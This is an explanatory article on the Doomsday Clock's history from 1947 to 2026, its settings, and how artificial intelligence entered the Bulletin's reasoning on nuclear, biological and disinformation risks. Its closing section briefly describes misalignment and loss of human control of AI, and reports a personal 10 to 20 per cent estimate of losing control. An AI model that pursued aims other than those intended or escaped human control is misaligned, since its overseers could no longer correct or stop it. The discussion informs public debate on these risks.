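# The Doomsday Clock as a warning about global catastrophe, and how it came to include AI

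## What the Clock is and how it was set from 1947 to 2006

The Doomsday Clock is a symbolic clock that represents the danger of a man-made global catastrophe by how close its hands are to midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (the Bulletin), a nonprofit organisation and magazine founded in Chicago in 1945, has kept it since 1947. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board (the Board), a panel of experts, now decides each January what time the Clock should show. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin announced a setting of 85 seconds to midnight, the closest so far. For its first sixty years the Clock mainly represented the danger of nuclear war. Since 2007 the Bulletin has also considered climate change and what it calls disruptive technologies, which have come to include artificial intelligence (AI).

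Midnight represents the catastrophe, which in the early decades meant nuclear war. The Bulletin's timeline, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, quotes a 1953 warning that "atomic explosions will strike midnight for Western civilization". The Bulletin now uses the word for any man-made disaster that ends civilisation as people know it, which is not quite the same as human extinction. The University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained* quotes the Bulletin's view that each of the major threats could leave the Earth "largely uninhabitable by human beings", which allows for some survivors. The image suits a war, which starts on a particular day, better than it suits a warming climate. Rachel Bronson, a former head of the Bulletin, has acknowledged that it is much harder to separate before from after with climate change. She defended the metaphor by pointing to tipping points, beyond which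 recovery would be very difficult, if possible at all.

The minutes do not convert into calendar time. In *The Doomsday Clockwork*, Benedict (2017), the Bulletin's executive director from 2005 to 2015, rejected the charge of fortune-telling. She wrote that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool" and that its keepers study events that have already happened and trends already under way. She compared them to a doctor who looks at laboratory tests and x-rays, talks to the patient and the family, and reaches a diagnosis. The comparison still implies some forecasting, since a diagnosis usually comes with a prognosis, and Benedict herself described the result as a judgement of what could happen if leaders and citizens fail to treat the condition. A setting is therefore a view of present danger with a conditional warning attached.

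### A magazine cover

The Clock's founders had worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicists James Franck and Leo Szilard, with several colleagues at the University of Chicago, signed a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area and then press Japan to surrender. Nearly 70 project staff later signed a petition against using the bomb. Neither had any effect, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. By September the Chicago scientists had formed the group that published the Bulletin, at first as a mimeographed newsletter.

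In 1947 the newsletter became a magazine and needed a cover. Hyman Goldsmith, its co-editor, asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf to design one for the June issue. Her husband, Alexander Langsdorf, was a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project. She first thought of using the symbol for uranium. Then, as Benedict tells it, she listened to the scientists arguing about the consequences of their work, felt their urgency, and sketched a clock to suggest how little time remained to bring atomic weapons under control.

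She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye". The Bulletin's timeline gives the same reason in slightly different words: seven minutes "seemed the right time on the page". *Popular Science*, in *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock*, calls the choice "something of an arbitrary" one. That is fair for the number, which she chose for the layout, but she chose the image of a clock carefully, in response to what the scientists were saying.

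The Clock's settings cannot be read as probabilities, because Langsdorf did not decide that seven minutes meant, say, a one per cent chance of nuclear war within a year. She had no reason to, since in 1947 her clock was a drawing that nobody had yet moved. It became a scale two years later, when the Bulletin's editor moved the minute hand from where she had happened to draw it. A move from six minutes to three therefore means that the people in charge of the Clock thought matters had become a good deal worse, not that the danger had doubled.

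### Who decides

For the first quarter of a century, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's founding editor, alone decided where to set the Clock's hand. He was a scientist, fluent in Russian, and a leader of the international disarmament movement. He based his decisions on constant conversations with scientists and other experts inside and outside governments, and explained his thinking in the magazine.

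Rabinowitch also wrote that the Clock was meant to reflect "basic changes in the level of continuous danger" in which people live in the nuclear age, not "the ups and downs of the international power struggle". On this view, the hand should move for a new class of weapon or a treaty that binds for years, but need not move for a confrontation that passes within days, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did in 1962.

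Rabinowitch died in 1973, and accounts differ on who took over. Benedict's 2017 article says the Science and Security Board became responsible that year, and other accounts repeat this. The Bulletin's timeline instead names the board of directors, and describes the directors still arguing over the setting in 1991. The timeline is probably right, because Benedict later described creating the present arrangement herself. In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, an interview with Mecklin (2025), she recalled restructuring the organisation in 2008 so that one board would look after money and communications, and a separate science and security board would advise on editorial content and decide whether to move the hand. Reports from the intervening years add to the uncertainty. *Time*, in its 1974 report *Science: Nearer to Doomsday*, credited that year's move to the Bulletin's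 editors, and the Bulletin's 1984 statement came from its editorial board.

If the timeline is correct, Rabinowitch made seven of the Clock's 27 moves, the directors made eleven and the present Board has made nine. None of the moves before 2007 followed the Bulletin's current procedure.

That procedure begins with monitoring by the Board's 18 members, whose backgrounds range from diplomacy and military history to nuclear science. The chair, Daniel Holz, is a University of Chicago physicist who works on general relativity in astrophysics and cosmology, according to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* page. Members follow figures such as the number and kinds of nuclear weapons, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, the acidity of the oceans and the rate of sea level rise. They also look at how governments and other institutions act, particularly whether they follow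 through on agreements they have negotiated.

The Board meets twice a year to discuss all this. Its members consult colleagues in other disciplines and seek the views of the Board of Sponsors, a separate group of distinguished supporters. The Board of Sponsors included 15 Nobel laureates when Benedict wrote in 2017, and the Bulletin's *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) gives the number as eight. The Board then settles on a time, which the Bulletin by custom announces in late January with a Clock statement explaining the reasons. The Bulletin reserves the right to move the hand at any time of year.

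The Board sets the time by judging whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in prior years, rather than by applying a formula to what it monitors. Bronson told *The Walrus*, in *The Doomsday Clock*, that nobody feeds data into a computer to get a number, although many of the Board's scientists do that sort of modelling in their own work.

The Board can use that question to decide which way to move the hand, but not how far. Because each answer is relative to an earlier one, every setting is the sum of Langsdorf's seven minutes and all the moves since. If the directors had moved the hand back too far in 1991, for example, the excess would have carried over into 1995 and beyond unless somebody chose to correct for it. The Board can make such corrections, but it has no fixed point on the dial to guide them.

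### The settings

The Bulletin has reset the Clock 27 times since its debut, according to its current overview, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*. The table lists the original setting and every change, with the main reasons the Bulletin gave for moves before 2007.

| Year | Time to midnight | Change | Main reasons given (moves before 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 min | – | Original cover design |
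| 1949 | 3 min | 4 min closer | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 min | 1 min closer | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 min | 5 min back | Superpowers avoid direct confrontation; scientific cooperation |
| 1963 | 12 min | 5 min back | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1968 | 7 min | 5 min closer | Wars in Asia and the Middle East; French and Chinese nuclear weapons |
| 1969 | 10 min | 3 min back | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
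| 1972 | 12 min | 2 min back | US–Soviet treaties on missile launchers and missile defence |
| 1974 | 9 min | 3 min closer | Indian nuclear test; superpowers modernise their arsenals |
| 1980 | 7 min | 2 min closer | Stalled arms talks; resource crises; irrational conduct by states |
| 1981 | 4 min | 3 min closer | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan; harder US nuclear posture |
| 1984 | 3 min | 1 min closer | Arms race; near-total breakdown of US–Soviet communication |
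| 1988 | 6 min | 3 min back | Treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles |
| 1990 | 10 min | 4 min back | Fall of Soviet-backed governments in Eastern Europe |
| 1991 | 17 min | 7 min back | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty; unilateral steps on both sides |
| 1995 | 14 min | 3 min closer | Fading hopes of a peace dividend; poorly secured nuclear sites |
| 1998 | 9 min | 5 min closer | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests |
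| 2002 | 7 min | 2 min closer | Unsecured nuclear material; US rejection of arms treaties |
| 2007 | 5 min | 2 min closer | – |
| 2010 | 6 min | 1 min back | – |
| 2012 | 5 min | 1 min closer | – |
| 2015 | 3 min | 2 min closer | – |
| 2017 | 2 min 30 s | 30 s closer | – |
| 2018 | 2 min | 30 s closer | – |
| 2020 | 100 s | 20 s closer | – |
| 2023 | 90 s | 10 s closer | – |
| 2025 | 89 s | 1 s closer | – |
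| 2026 | 85 s | 4 s closer | – |

The hand first moved in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested a nuclear device at a remote site in Central Asia. Its design closely resembled that of a bomb the United States had used on Japan four years earlier. Moscow denied the test, but President Harry Truman told the American public about it. After consulting his colleagues, Rabinowitch moved the Clock from seven minutes to midnight to three minutes. The test was a basic change in Rabinowitch's sense because it ended the United States' nuclear monopoly. The Bulletin thought Americans had "reason to be deeply alarmed", but it did not advise them that "doomsday is near" or that they should expect bombs to fall on them within a month or a year.

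The Clock moved to two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the development of the hydrogen bomb. The United States had decided to build one despite opposition from many nuclear scientists, and its first test of a thermonuclear device obliterated a Pacific islet in the autumn of 1952. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb nine months later. The Clock was not set closer to midnight until 2020.

These two moves are hard to reconcile with a fixed scale. The hand moved four minutes for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but only one when both superpowers had a far more powerful kind of weapon. By then Rabinowitch had only three minutes left, and another four-minute move would have carried the hand past midnight. As the Clock nears midnight, each minute has to represent a greater increase in danger. Its keepers faced the same problem much later, when they began to count in seconds.

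In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which made deep cuts in the long-range nuclear weapons that each side deployed. Unilateral steps also took most missiles and bombers in both countries off hair-trigger alert. The directors vigorously debated how far back to move the clock and settled on 17 minutes to midnight, which was outside the portion of the clock face that Langsdorf had drawn. The Bulletin announced the change in *A new era*, the lead editorial of its December issue. The editorial came out on 26 November, a month before the Soviet Union formally dissolved, though later accounts often place the move after the Soviet collapse. The directors were responding to arms cuts and the end of the Cold War, and could not yet know what would become of the Soviet arsenal. By 1995 they were worried that terrorists might exploit poorly secured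 nuclear facilities on former Soviet territory, and they moved the clock three minutes closer to midnight.

Most of the other moves before 2007 fit Rabinowitch's standard fairly well. Five of the seven moves away from midnight followed arms treaties, and several of the moves towards it followed new weapons or new nuclear states. The 1960 move fits less clearly. According to the Bulletin's timeline, the 1963 test ban was the first concrete progress in slowing the arms race, so there was none to reward in 1960. Rabinowitch moved the Clock back five minutes because the superpowers had avoided direct confrontation in regional conflicts such as the Suez Crisis of 1956, and scientists from both sides had begun to meet. This could count as a lasting change in the level of danger, but deciding whether it does takes more judgement than counting treaties.

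The Clock's moves in the early 1980s fit Rabinowitch's intention least well, because they came close to registering the ups and downs he had wanted to leave out. In 1980 the Bulletin wrote of a drift towards disaster "in almost all realms of social activity", which reaches well beyond nuclear weapons. Its reasons for the 1981 move included the election of Ronald Reagan and President Jimmy Carter's withdrawal from the Moscow Olympics. Its reasons for the 1984 move focused on the lack of communication between Washington and Moscow. The directors did have a case, since a breakdown in communication makes it harder to stop a crisis from becoming a war.

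In 2017 Benedict defended the Clock's even-handedness by writing that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight "almost as often" as towards it. By then the hand had moved back eight times and forward fourteen, so "almost" is generous. The phrase fits the period up to 2006 better, when the count was seven back and ten forward. Those moves totalled 29 minutes in each direction, so the 2002 move returned the hand to seven minutes to midnight, where Langsdorf had first put it. The matching setting does not show that the danger was the same. In 1947 only the United States had the bomb. By 2002 other countries, including India and Pakistan, had tested one, and the Bulletin was also worried about nuclear material that nobody could account for. The hand stayed at seven minutes until January 2007.

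## 2007 to 2022: climate change and new technologies are added

On 17 January 2007 the Bulletin's directors moved the clock from seven to five minutes to midnight and, for the first time, counted climate change among their reasons. Most of their case still concerned nuclear weapons. *5 minutes to midnight* (2007) cited North Korea's recent nuclear test, Iran's nuclear ambitions, a renewed American emphasis on the military usefulness of nuclear weapons, poorly secured nuclear material, and the roughly 26,000 warheads that the United States and Russia still held. It described the dangers of climate change as "nearly as dire as those posed by nuclear weapons".

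The directors accepted that warming would do its damage more slowly than a war, but argued that over three to four decades it could drastically harm the habitats on which human societies depend. They expected floods and spreading deserts to threaten farmland, rising seas to threaten coastal cities, and these pressures to contribute to mass migration and even to wars over land and water. They also warned that countries turning to nuclear power to cut their emissions might build enrichment plants, which operators could easily modify to make uranium for bombs.

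In 2007 the directors decided that the Clock should represent how close humanity was to destroying itself with any technology of its own making, not only nuclear weapons. Bronson later explained the decision in Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication, and called it one of the most controversial the organisation has taken. In 1947 there was no need to choose between the two meanings, because only nuclear weapons had that power. The Bulletin's contributors began to warn about changes to the atmosphere in the early 1960s, and a 1978 cover story gave an "unqualified yes" to the question of whether mankind was warming the Earth.

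Climate change fits Rabinowitch's standard, which the directors quoted, because warming raises the "level of continuous danger" over decades and does not come and go with diplomatic quarrels. But the directors gave it less weight than nuclear danger. Although they discussed ways of cutting emissions, the ten proposals for a safer world at the end of the text all concerned nuclear weapons, nuclear materials or nuclear power.

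They were also less careful with the new subject, climate change. They wrote that business as usual would warm the world by 2.8°C before 2100 and raise the sea by some 80 feet, without giving a separate date for the rise. A rise that large would take many centuries. In its report the following month, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on climate change, projected a rise of less than a metre by the 2090s.

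### How the hand moved from 2010 to 2022

The hand has moved away from midnight only once since 1991, by a single minute in January 2010. The Science and Security Board, which had by then taken over setting the clock, saw a more "hopeful state of world affairs" on both nuclear weapons and climate, according to *Physics Today*'s *Doomsday Clock now at 6 minutes to midnight* (2010). Leaders of nuclear-armed states were cooperating on large cuts to their arsenals. At a conference in Copenhagen a month earlier, industrialised and developing countries had agreed to take responsibility for their emissions and to limit warming to 2°C. These were mostly promises, and the United States and Russia did not sign New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, until April 2010.

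In January 2012 the Board moved the Clock to five minutes to midnight, reversing its one-minute change of 2010. In the Bulletin's *It is 5 minutes to midnight*, which its website dates to 2013, the Board wrote that world leaders had seemed ready to address global threats two years earlier, but that in many cases the trend had stalled or reversed. New START was in force, but the United States, China and several other countries had not acted on the treaty banning nuclear tests. The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant had raised new questions about reactor safety. On climate, the Board relied on a projection that the world had about five years to start building alternatives to fossil fuels, because new power stations would produce emissions for 40 to 50 years. The moves of 2010 and 2012 followed the rise and fall of political hopes, which is close to the kind of change Rabinowitch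 had not wanted the Clock to reflect.

In January 2015 the Board moved the hand from five minutes to midnight to three. In a statement that *The Review of Religions* reprinted as *Three Minutes and Counting*, the Board acknowledged progress in renewable energy but judged current efforts "entirely insufficient" to prevent catastrophic warming. It also worried that the United States and Russia were modernising their nuclear weapons. Sandberg (2015), in *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight*, noted that the Clock had not been so close to midnight since 1984, which he called the coldest of the Cold War years.

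In January 2017, the Board moved the Clock by less than a minute for the first time, setting it at two and a half minutes to midnight. Its main complaint was that governments had failed "to come effectively to grips" with nuclear weapons and climate change, as NTI's *"Doomsday Clock" Moves Closest to Midnight Since the Cold War* reported. Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, added that the Board had mentioned the rise of nationalist movements and President Donald Trump's rhetoric on nuclear issues. The Board said it moved the Clock only half a minute because Trump had been in office for six days and had had little opportunity to act.

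A year later the Board moved the hand another 30 seconds, to two minutes to midnight. The Bulletin's *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) placed the greatest risks of the past year "in the nuclear realm". North Korea had tested what experts took to be a true thermonuclear device, and then a missile with a range of more than 8,000 kilometres. Trump and Kim Jong-un, the North Korean leader, had traded threats. The Board thought the nuclear, climate and information dangers were enough to justify the move, but it also blamed a breakdown in the international order, which it said recent American actions had made worse.

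The Board left the hand at two minutes in 2019. In January 2020 it moved the hand 20 seconds closer, to 100 seconds to midnight, the first setting given in seconds. Whole minutes had become too coarse, since a one-minute move would have halved the time left. Bronson titled her covering letter for the Bulletin "Inside the two-minute warning". In American football, the two-minute warning is the stoppage when two minutes remain to play.

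The Clock now stood closer to midnight than at any time in the Cold War, when the superpowers had tens of thousands more nuclear weapons. The Board conceded in the Bulletin's *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020) that this "demands serious explanation". It answered that the nuclear and climate trends had not improved, and that political leaders were dismantling the means they had used to manage these dangers. The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had ended in 2019, the United States was suggesting that it would not extend New START, and the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme was breaking down. Because the Board moved the hand largely in response to weakened safeguards, comparing warhead numbers with those of the 1980s does not settle whether it was right.

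Within weeks of that announcement COVID-19 had become a pandemic, yet in January 2021 the Board left the Clock at 100 seconds. Bronson explained why in a University of Chicago podcast. The Board did not want to "double count", because it had already moved the hand in 2020 over signs that the world could not manage global threats. It also saw some bright spots, and it did not regard the pandemic as a man-made existential threat, meaning one that could end civilisation. The 2021 Clock statement described the pandemic's consequences as grave and lasting but not enough to "obliterate civilization".

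The last of these reasons is the strongest, because it follows from what midnight means. The argument about double counting is less convincing, because stronger evidence of a danger normally raises an estimate of it, and a weakness that the Board suspected in 2020 became obvious in 2021. Bronson herself worried that hostile states and groups had now learned how badly the world would handle a biological attack.

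The Clock stayed at 100 seconds again in 2022, although in the Bulletin's *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2022) the Board credited the new American administration with extending New START and opening talks with Russia on strategic stability.

### AI on the watch list

The Board was warning about AI by January 2014, although it did not yet use the term. The Bulletin's *Five Minutes Is Too Close* (2014), a letter to the United Nations Secretary-General, described a range of emerging dangers "from cyber weapons to killer robots". The Board wrote that sophisticated robots might help governments respond to disasters, or that someone might program them to hunt and kill people. It attributed the problem to the growth of computing power, which it said had increased a billion-fold between 1965 and 2008, and asked for new rules on military robotics. The Clock stayed at five minutes to midnight that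 year, mainly because of nuclear weapons and climate change.

In 2017 the Board wrote that emerging technologies posed "potentially existential threats" that were "limited at the current time", and that society should monitor them and, where possible, anticipate them. In 2018 it repeated the warning and named weapons that make "kill" decisions without human supervision as a potential risk to global security, along with the hacking of internet-connected devices and the misuse of synthetic biology. None of these was a main reason the Clock moved that year.

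In the Bulletin's *A new abnormal* (2019), the Board referred to AI by name, describing the progress of "machine intelligence—often called artificial intelligence or AI" as rapid and largely unmanaged. It was still particularly concerned about autonomous weapons, but it also expected AI to have growing military, economic and social effects in the coming decades. It asked governments to develop a cooperative system for managing those effects. The Board kept AI among the technologies it was watching and did not move the Clock's hand.

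The 2020 statement linked AI more closely to nuclear weapons, the Clock's original subject. The Board wrote that armed forces were now using AI in command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. It warned that hackers could manipulate these systems and said that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. It also thought that fast, automated and increasingly AI-assisted warfare could end in global catastrophe. AI in command and control could lead to catastrophe more directly than a battlefield robot could, but the Board did not mention AI when it explained why it had moved the hand 20 seconds closer to midnight.

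Disinformation played a larger part in the Clock's settings. In 2018 the Board listed online deception campaigns among the conditions it said justified moving the Clock. By 2020 it was calling "cyber-enabled information warfare" a threat multiplier, something that makes other dangers more likely or harder to manage. It reasoned that people who cannot agree on facts cannot agree on what to do about nuclear weapons or the climate, and that a convincing falsehood might provoke a war. In 2021 Bronson applied the same idea to false information about the pandemic.

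The Board blamed political leaders who lied and the internet, which let them reach a worldwide audience cheaply. AI was not yet the main concern, but it contributed through deepfakes, the realistic fake recordings that the Board singled out in 2020. The Board therefore counted a danger that AI added to, but treated AI itself as something to watch.

### One number for several dangers

By 2016 the Clock covered so many threats that some observers doubted it could still convey a clear message. *Live Science*'s *Is the Doomsday Clock Still Relevant?* reported the views of Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg thought that the mixture, which the article called a "grab bag of threats" in paraphrasing him, had made the symbol less clear. He argued that many people feel paralysed when climate change is added to a problem as hard as nuclear proliferation, and that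 they do better with smaller tasks, such as fitting nuclear weapons with devices that prevent accidental detonation. He also complained that the Clock's keepers did not explain how they factored in future risks such as AI.

Writing in Canada's *National Post* in 2018, Tristin Hopper objected to measuring climate change and nuclear war on a single scale, which suggests that the two are comparable. Hopper agreed that climate change gave people plenty to worry about, but argued that it was far less serious than total nuclear destruction.

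Holz, the Board's chair, has conceded much of Hopper's point. In an interview with Shapira (2026), host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he agreed that climate change, with everything else held the same, is not at the level of a full nuclear war on the timescales under discussion. But he argued that everything else will not stay the same, because climate change could drive tens or hundreds of millions of people from their homes and lead countries to fight over water and farmland. One of those conflicts could become nuclear, and Holz asked whether that would be a climate catastrophe or a nuclear one. He raised the same question about an AI system that launched nuclear weapons by mistake. When he tried to write an equation for the danger, he found that even mild links between threats changed the result radically.

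Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this can happen. Suppose the chance of nuclear war over some period is 10% without a climate crisis and 30% with one, and the chance of a climate crisis is 50%. The overall chance of nuclear war is then 20%, the average of the two. Climate change has doubled the risk from 10%, but a list of the causes of death after such a war would include only nuclear weapons.

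This is a good answer to Hopper, because it shows that a danger can belong on the Clock even if it couldn't end civilisation alone. It also gives people who feel paralysed a reason to act, because reducing one danger can reduce another. In the example, if governments halved the chance of a climate crisis to 25%, the chance of nuclear war would fall from 20% to 15% without any new arms treaty. But the answer depends on how strongly the dangers are linked, and the Board has not published estimates of this.

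It also doesn't show that one number is the best way to report the result. Suppose the chance of a climate crisis fell to 25%, but worsening relations between nuclear powers raised the chance of war by five percentage points, to 15% without a crisis and 35% with one. The overall chance of war would again be 20%, so a clock based on that figure would not move, even though the chance of a climate crisis had halved and the danger from relations between nuclear powers had grown.

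The Board may also have weighed good news against bad in January 2016, when it left the hand at three minutes to midnight a few weeks after governments had reached the Paris climate agreement. According to *Live Science*, the Board pointed out that the accord was not binding, and cited more modern nuclear weapons and rising hostility between the great powers. The Clock statement showed which way the Board thought each danger was heading, but not how it had weighed the good news against the bad.

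Bronson supports a combined setting because it draws attention to one simple question, whether humanity is at greater risk than before. The setting answers that question, but it cannot show which dangers changed or by how much. The Clock statements identify the dangers but not the size of each change. In 2007 the directors did not divide the two-minute move between nuclear weapons and climate change, and in 2020 the Board did not say whether any of the 20-second move was for AI.

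## 2023 to 2026: how AI entered the Clock's reasoning

The Board moved the Clock three times between January 2023 and January 2026, from 100 to 85 seconds to midnight, and did not move it in 2024. It has not attributed any of these moves to AI alone. The Board did not mention AI in its main 2023 statement, but by 2026 it was discussing AI in connection with biology, armed forces and public information.

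On 24 January 2023 the Board moved the hand ten seconds closer, to 90 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin's *A time of unprecedented danger* (2023) attributed the move "largely (though not exclusively)" to the war in Ukraine. Russia had made thinly veiled threats to use nuclear weapons and had brought the fighting to the Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia nuclear sites. The Board also argued that the war was holding back action on climate change, because countries that had depended on Russian oil and gas were investing in new gas supplies.

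OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two months earlier, but the Board did not mention AI in this text. The Bulletin's press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023), did not include AI among the technological dangers either. Those were mainly disinformation, surveillance and Russian threats against satellites. The Board also reported some good technological news in *Время беспрецедентной опасности* (2023), the Russian edition of the full statement. It noted that Russian cyberattacks had failed to coerce Ukraine, and it thought that large constellations of small satellites would be hard to attack and so should contribute to stability.

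The Board kept the Clock at 90 seconds in January 2024, but warned in the Bulletin's *A moment of historic danger* (2024) that this was not a sign that the situation had eased. Russia had suspended New START and announced it was placing nuclear weapons in Belarus, the three largest nuclear powers were spending heavily on their arsenals, and 2023 had been the hottest year on record. This time the Board also gave AI its own heading, and the Bulletin's press release listed AI alongside wars, nuclear threats, climate change and biological threats (Starkey, 2024).

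Under the heading "The dangers of AI", the Board reported a dispute without taking a side. Some respected experts were concerned that further advances could create existential risks, while others thought such claims distracted from the harm AI could already do. Either way, the Board wrote, AI was a "paradigmatic disruptive technology". It then discussed dangers that do not depend on who is right, such as disinformation and weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It acknowledged that putting AI in control of important physical systems, especially nuclear weapons, could pose "a direct existential threat to humanity".

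In an accompanying section, *AI and other disruptive technologies to watch* (2024), the Board argued that AI can pose a physical threat only through a link to devices that can change the physical world. If someone connected a nuclear launch button to ChatGPT, the Board wrote, humanity would certainly face an existential threat, but it "would be from nuclear weapons, not AI".

This argument is weaker than it seems. All software needs some way to affect the physical world, but that can be a person who acts on its advice rather than a device. In the same year's statement, the Board worried that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help people obtain and use biological agents when they lacked the know-how to do so themselves. Labeling a nuclear war launched by AI as purely nuclear is also a choice.

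Describing the Board's position in February 2024, Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said that when AI researchers began to call their own technology an existential threat, the Bulletin found this "very familiar" and thought it should listen. But she said the Bulletin was "not yet convinced that it's existential", or that it was more than a tool people still controlled.

On 28 January 2025 the Board moved the Clock one second closer to midnight, to 89 seconds. In the Bulletin's *Closer than ever* (2025), it explained that the trends it feared had continued and that national leaders had failed to change course. It said people should treat even a one-second move as a sign of extreme danger because the world was already so close to catastrophe. It also warned that the war in Ukraine could still turn nuclear, the fighting in the Middle East could spread, and arms control was collapsing.

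The Board's main 2025 text covered what people were doing with AI, or might soon do, and did not return to the dispute over existential risk. Armed forces had used systems incorporating AI to choose targets in Ukraine and the Middle East. AI was making false information easier to spread and harder to detect. The Board's concern about biological weapons had also grown, from unskilled individuals in 2024 to terrorists or countries that might design weapons for which no countermeasures exist. *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025) quoted Herb Lin, a Board member who studies cyber policy at Stanford University, asking how and when, if at all, AI should support decisions about nuclear weapons, even if a human always makes the final one.

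On 27 January 2026 the Board moved the Clock four seconds closer to midnight, to 85 seconds, mainly because of relations between the great powers. It attributed the move to a "failure of leadership", writing that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had become more aggressive and nationalistic. The Bulletin's *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) described three conflicts involving nuclear-armed states the previous year: the war in Ukraine, four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, and Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. The New START nuclear arms treaty was also about to expire, and did so in February.

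AI was one of several reasons the Clock moved to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) listed expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and then AI and disinformation among the major threats that had worsened. The Bulletin's main text has a paragraph on AI, and two of the four remedies at the end concern it. One is cooperation to make it less likely that anyone will use AI to create biological threats. The other is talks between the United States, Russia and China on AI in their armed forces, particularly in nuclear command and control.

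### How AI could contribute to catastrophe

The Board made most of its 2026 case on AI in the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), one of four sections that accompany the main text. It covered pathogens at more length in the section on biology. Holz told Shapira that Board members work in separate groups, which write papers on their own subjects and present them to the others. That may be why the case on AI is spread across several places.

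AI could lead to catastrophe most directly through nuclear weapons. Armed forces increasingly use AI for command and control, planning, logistics and cybersecurity. The Board considered logistics and planning relatively benign uses, and worried most about AI's role in decisions to use weapons. It cited the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. He had said that a human would always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems that support that decision.

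The Board replied that even then "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems" could be a serious danger. A black-box system is one whose users cannot see how it reaches its results. Such a system might report an incoming attack when a president has only minutes to respond. The president could ignore the report, but would have little means of checking it and might know almost nothing about the attack from any other source. The commander's assurance rules out the launch button wired to ChatGPT that the Board had imagined in 2024, but not this situation.

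The second route is the design of new pathogens. In its 2026 section on biology, the Bulletin distinguished between AI tools that help people design new biological threats and those that make existing agents easier to obtain. Easier access increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, while better design could make the worst attack more severe. The Board's evidence was mainly about design. Tools for designing proteins had become more powerful, and genomic language models could now design new, functional viruses.

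The Board concluded that the risk had increased over the past year because these tools have few safeguards and surprise strongly favours an attacker. It is reasonable to think the risk rose, but the Board gave little idea of how large it is. Someone who had designed a virus on a computer would still have to make and release it, and the virus would have to spread. The Board did not say how much AI helps with those steps. It was more tentative in the technology section, where it wrote only that some researchers were concerned about AI-designed pathogens.

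AI also contributes to catastrophe indirectly, by corrupting public information. The Board had long regarded disinformation as a threat multiplier, and it has become firmer about AI's role. In 2024 it wrote that AI-enabled corruption of information "may be an important factor" in preventing the world from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In 2026 it wrote that such distortion "will likely remain an important obstacle". It cited better deepfakes, media platforms cutting back on moderation, and President Trump's sharing of AI-generated videos about "medbeds", an imaginary medical technology.

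The Board had good evidence that people use AI to deceive the public, but less evidence that this has made a catastrophe more likely. The medbed videos were about health care. The Board also reported disinformation campaigns during the fighting between India and Pakistan, when a convincing fake could have been extremely dangerous, but it did not say that anyone had used AI in them.

The Board's remaining concern is weak regulation, which makes the other dangers harder to control but is not itself a route to catastrophe. In 2024 the Board welcomed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, the European Union's proposed rules and an international declaration on AI risks, but called them "only tiny steps". By 2026 the Trump administration had revoked the order, and the American government and industry lobbyists were pressing the European Union to delay or weaken its AI Act. The Board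 added that private companies had few if any incentives to put safety first.

This part of the case is closest to how the Board usually sets the Clock. In 2020 it moved the hand largely because governments were dismantling nuclear agreements, and the revocation of Biden's order is a similar event, with a date and a government responsible for it. The comparison has limits, because the nuclear treaties had restrained arsenals for decades, whereas the Board noted in 2024 that the part of the order meant to stop people engineering dangerous biological materials was not legally binding.

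### Misalignment and loss of control

In all these cases people misuse AI, trust it too much or fail to regulate it. Many researchers also worry about misalignment, in which an AI system fails to pursue the aims its makers or users intended, and about a system so capable that nobody could stop it. The Board did not name misalignment or loss of human control in the main 2026 statement or in the sections on disruptive technologies, nuclear weapons, climate change and biology.

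The Board was less explicit about existential risks from AI in 2026 than in 2024, when it told readers that some respected experts feared them. In 2026 it mentioned only "significant public debate" about potential risks, which it linked to the growing use of language models in critical processes and their tendency to "hallucinate", or produce false statements.

In his early 2026 interview with Holz, Shapira put the chance that humanity will lose control of a superintelligent AI by 2050 at around 50%, and asked Holz for his own figure. Holz said he would probably end up in the range of 10% or 20%, with big uncertainties, and was open to the possibility that it should be much higher. This was his personal estimate, not the Board's.

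The meaning of the estimate is not entirely clear. Shapira asked first about "doom" from uncontrollable AI and then about the loss of control itself, and he later described Holz's answer as a chance of everyone's extinction. Holz did not correct him, but he said he was "more fuzzy" about what would happen once people could no longer turn a system off, and he declined to say that everyone would then be doomed. The safest reading is that Holz sees a 10 to 20% chance of people losing control of AI, which might or might not end in catastrophe.

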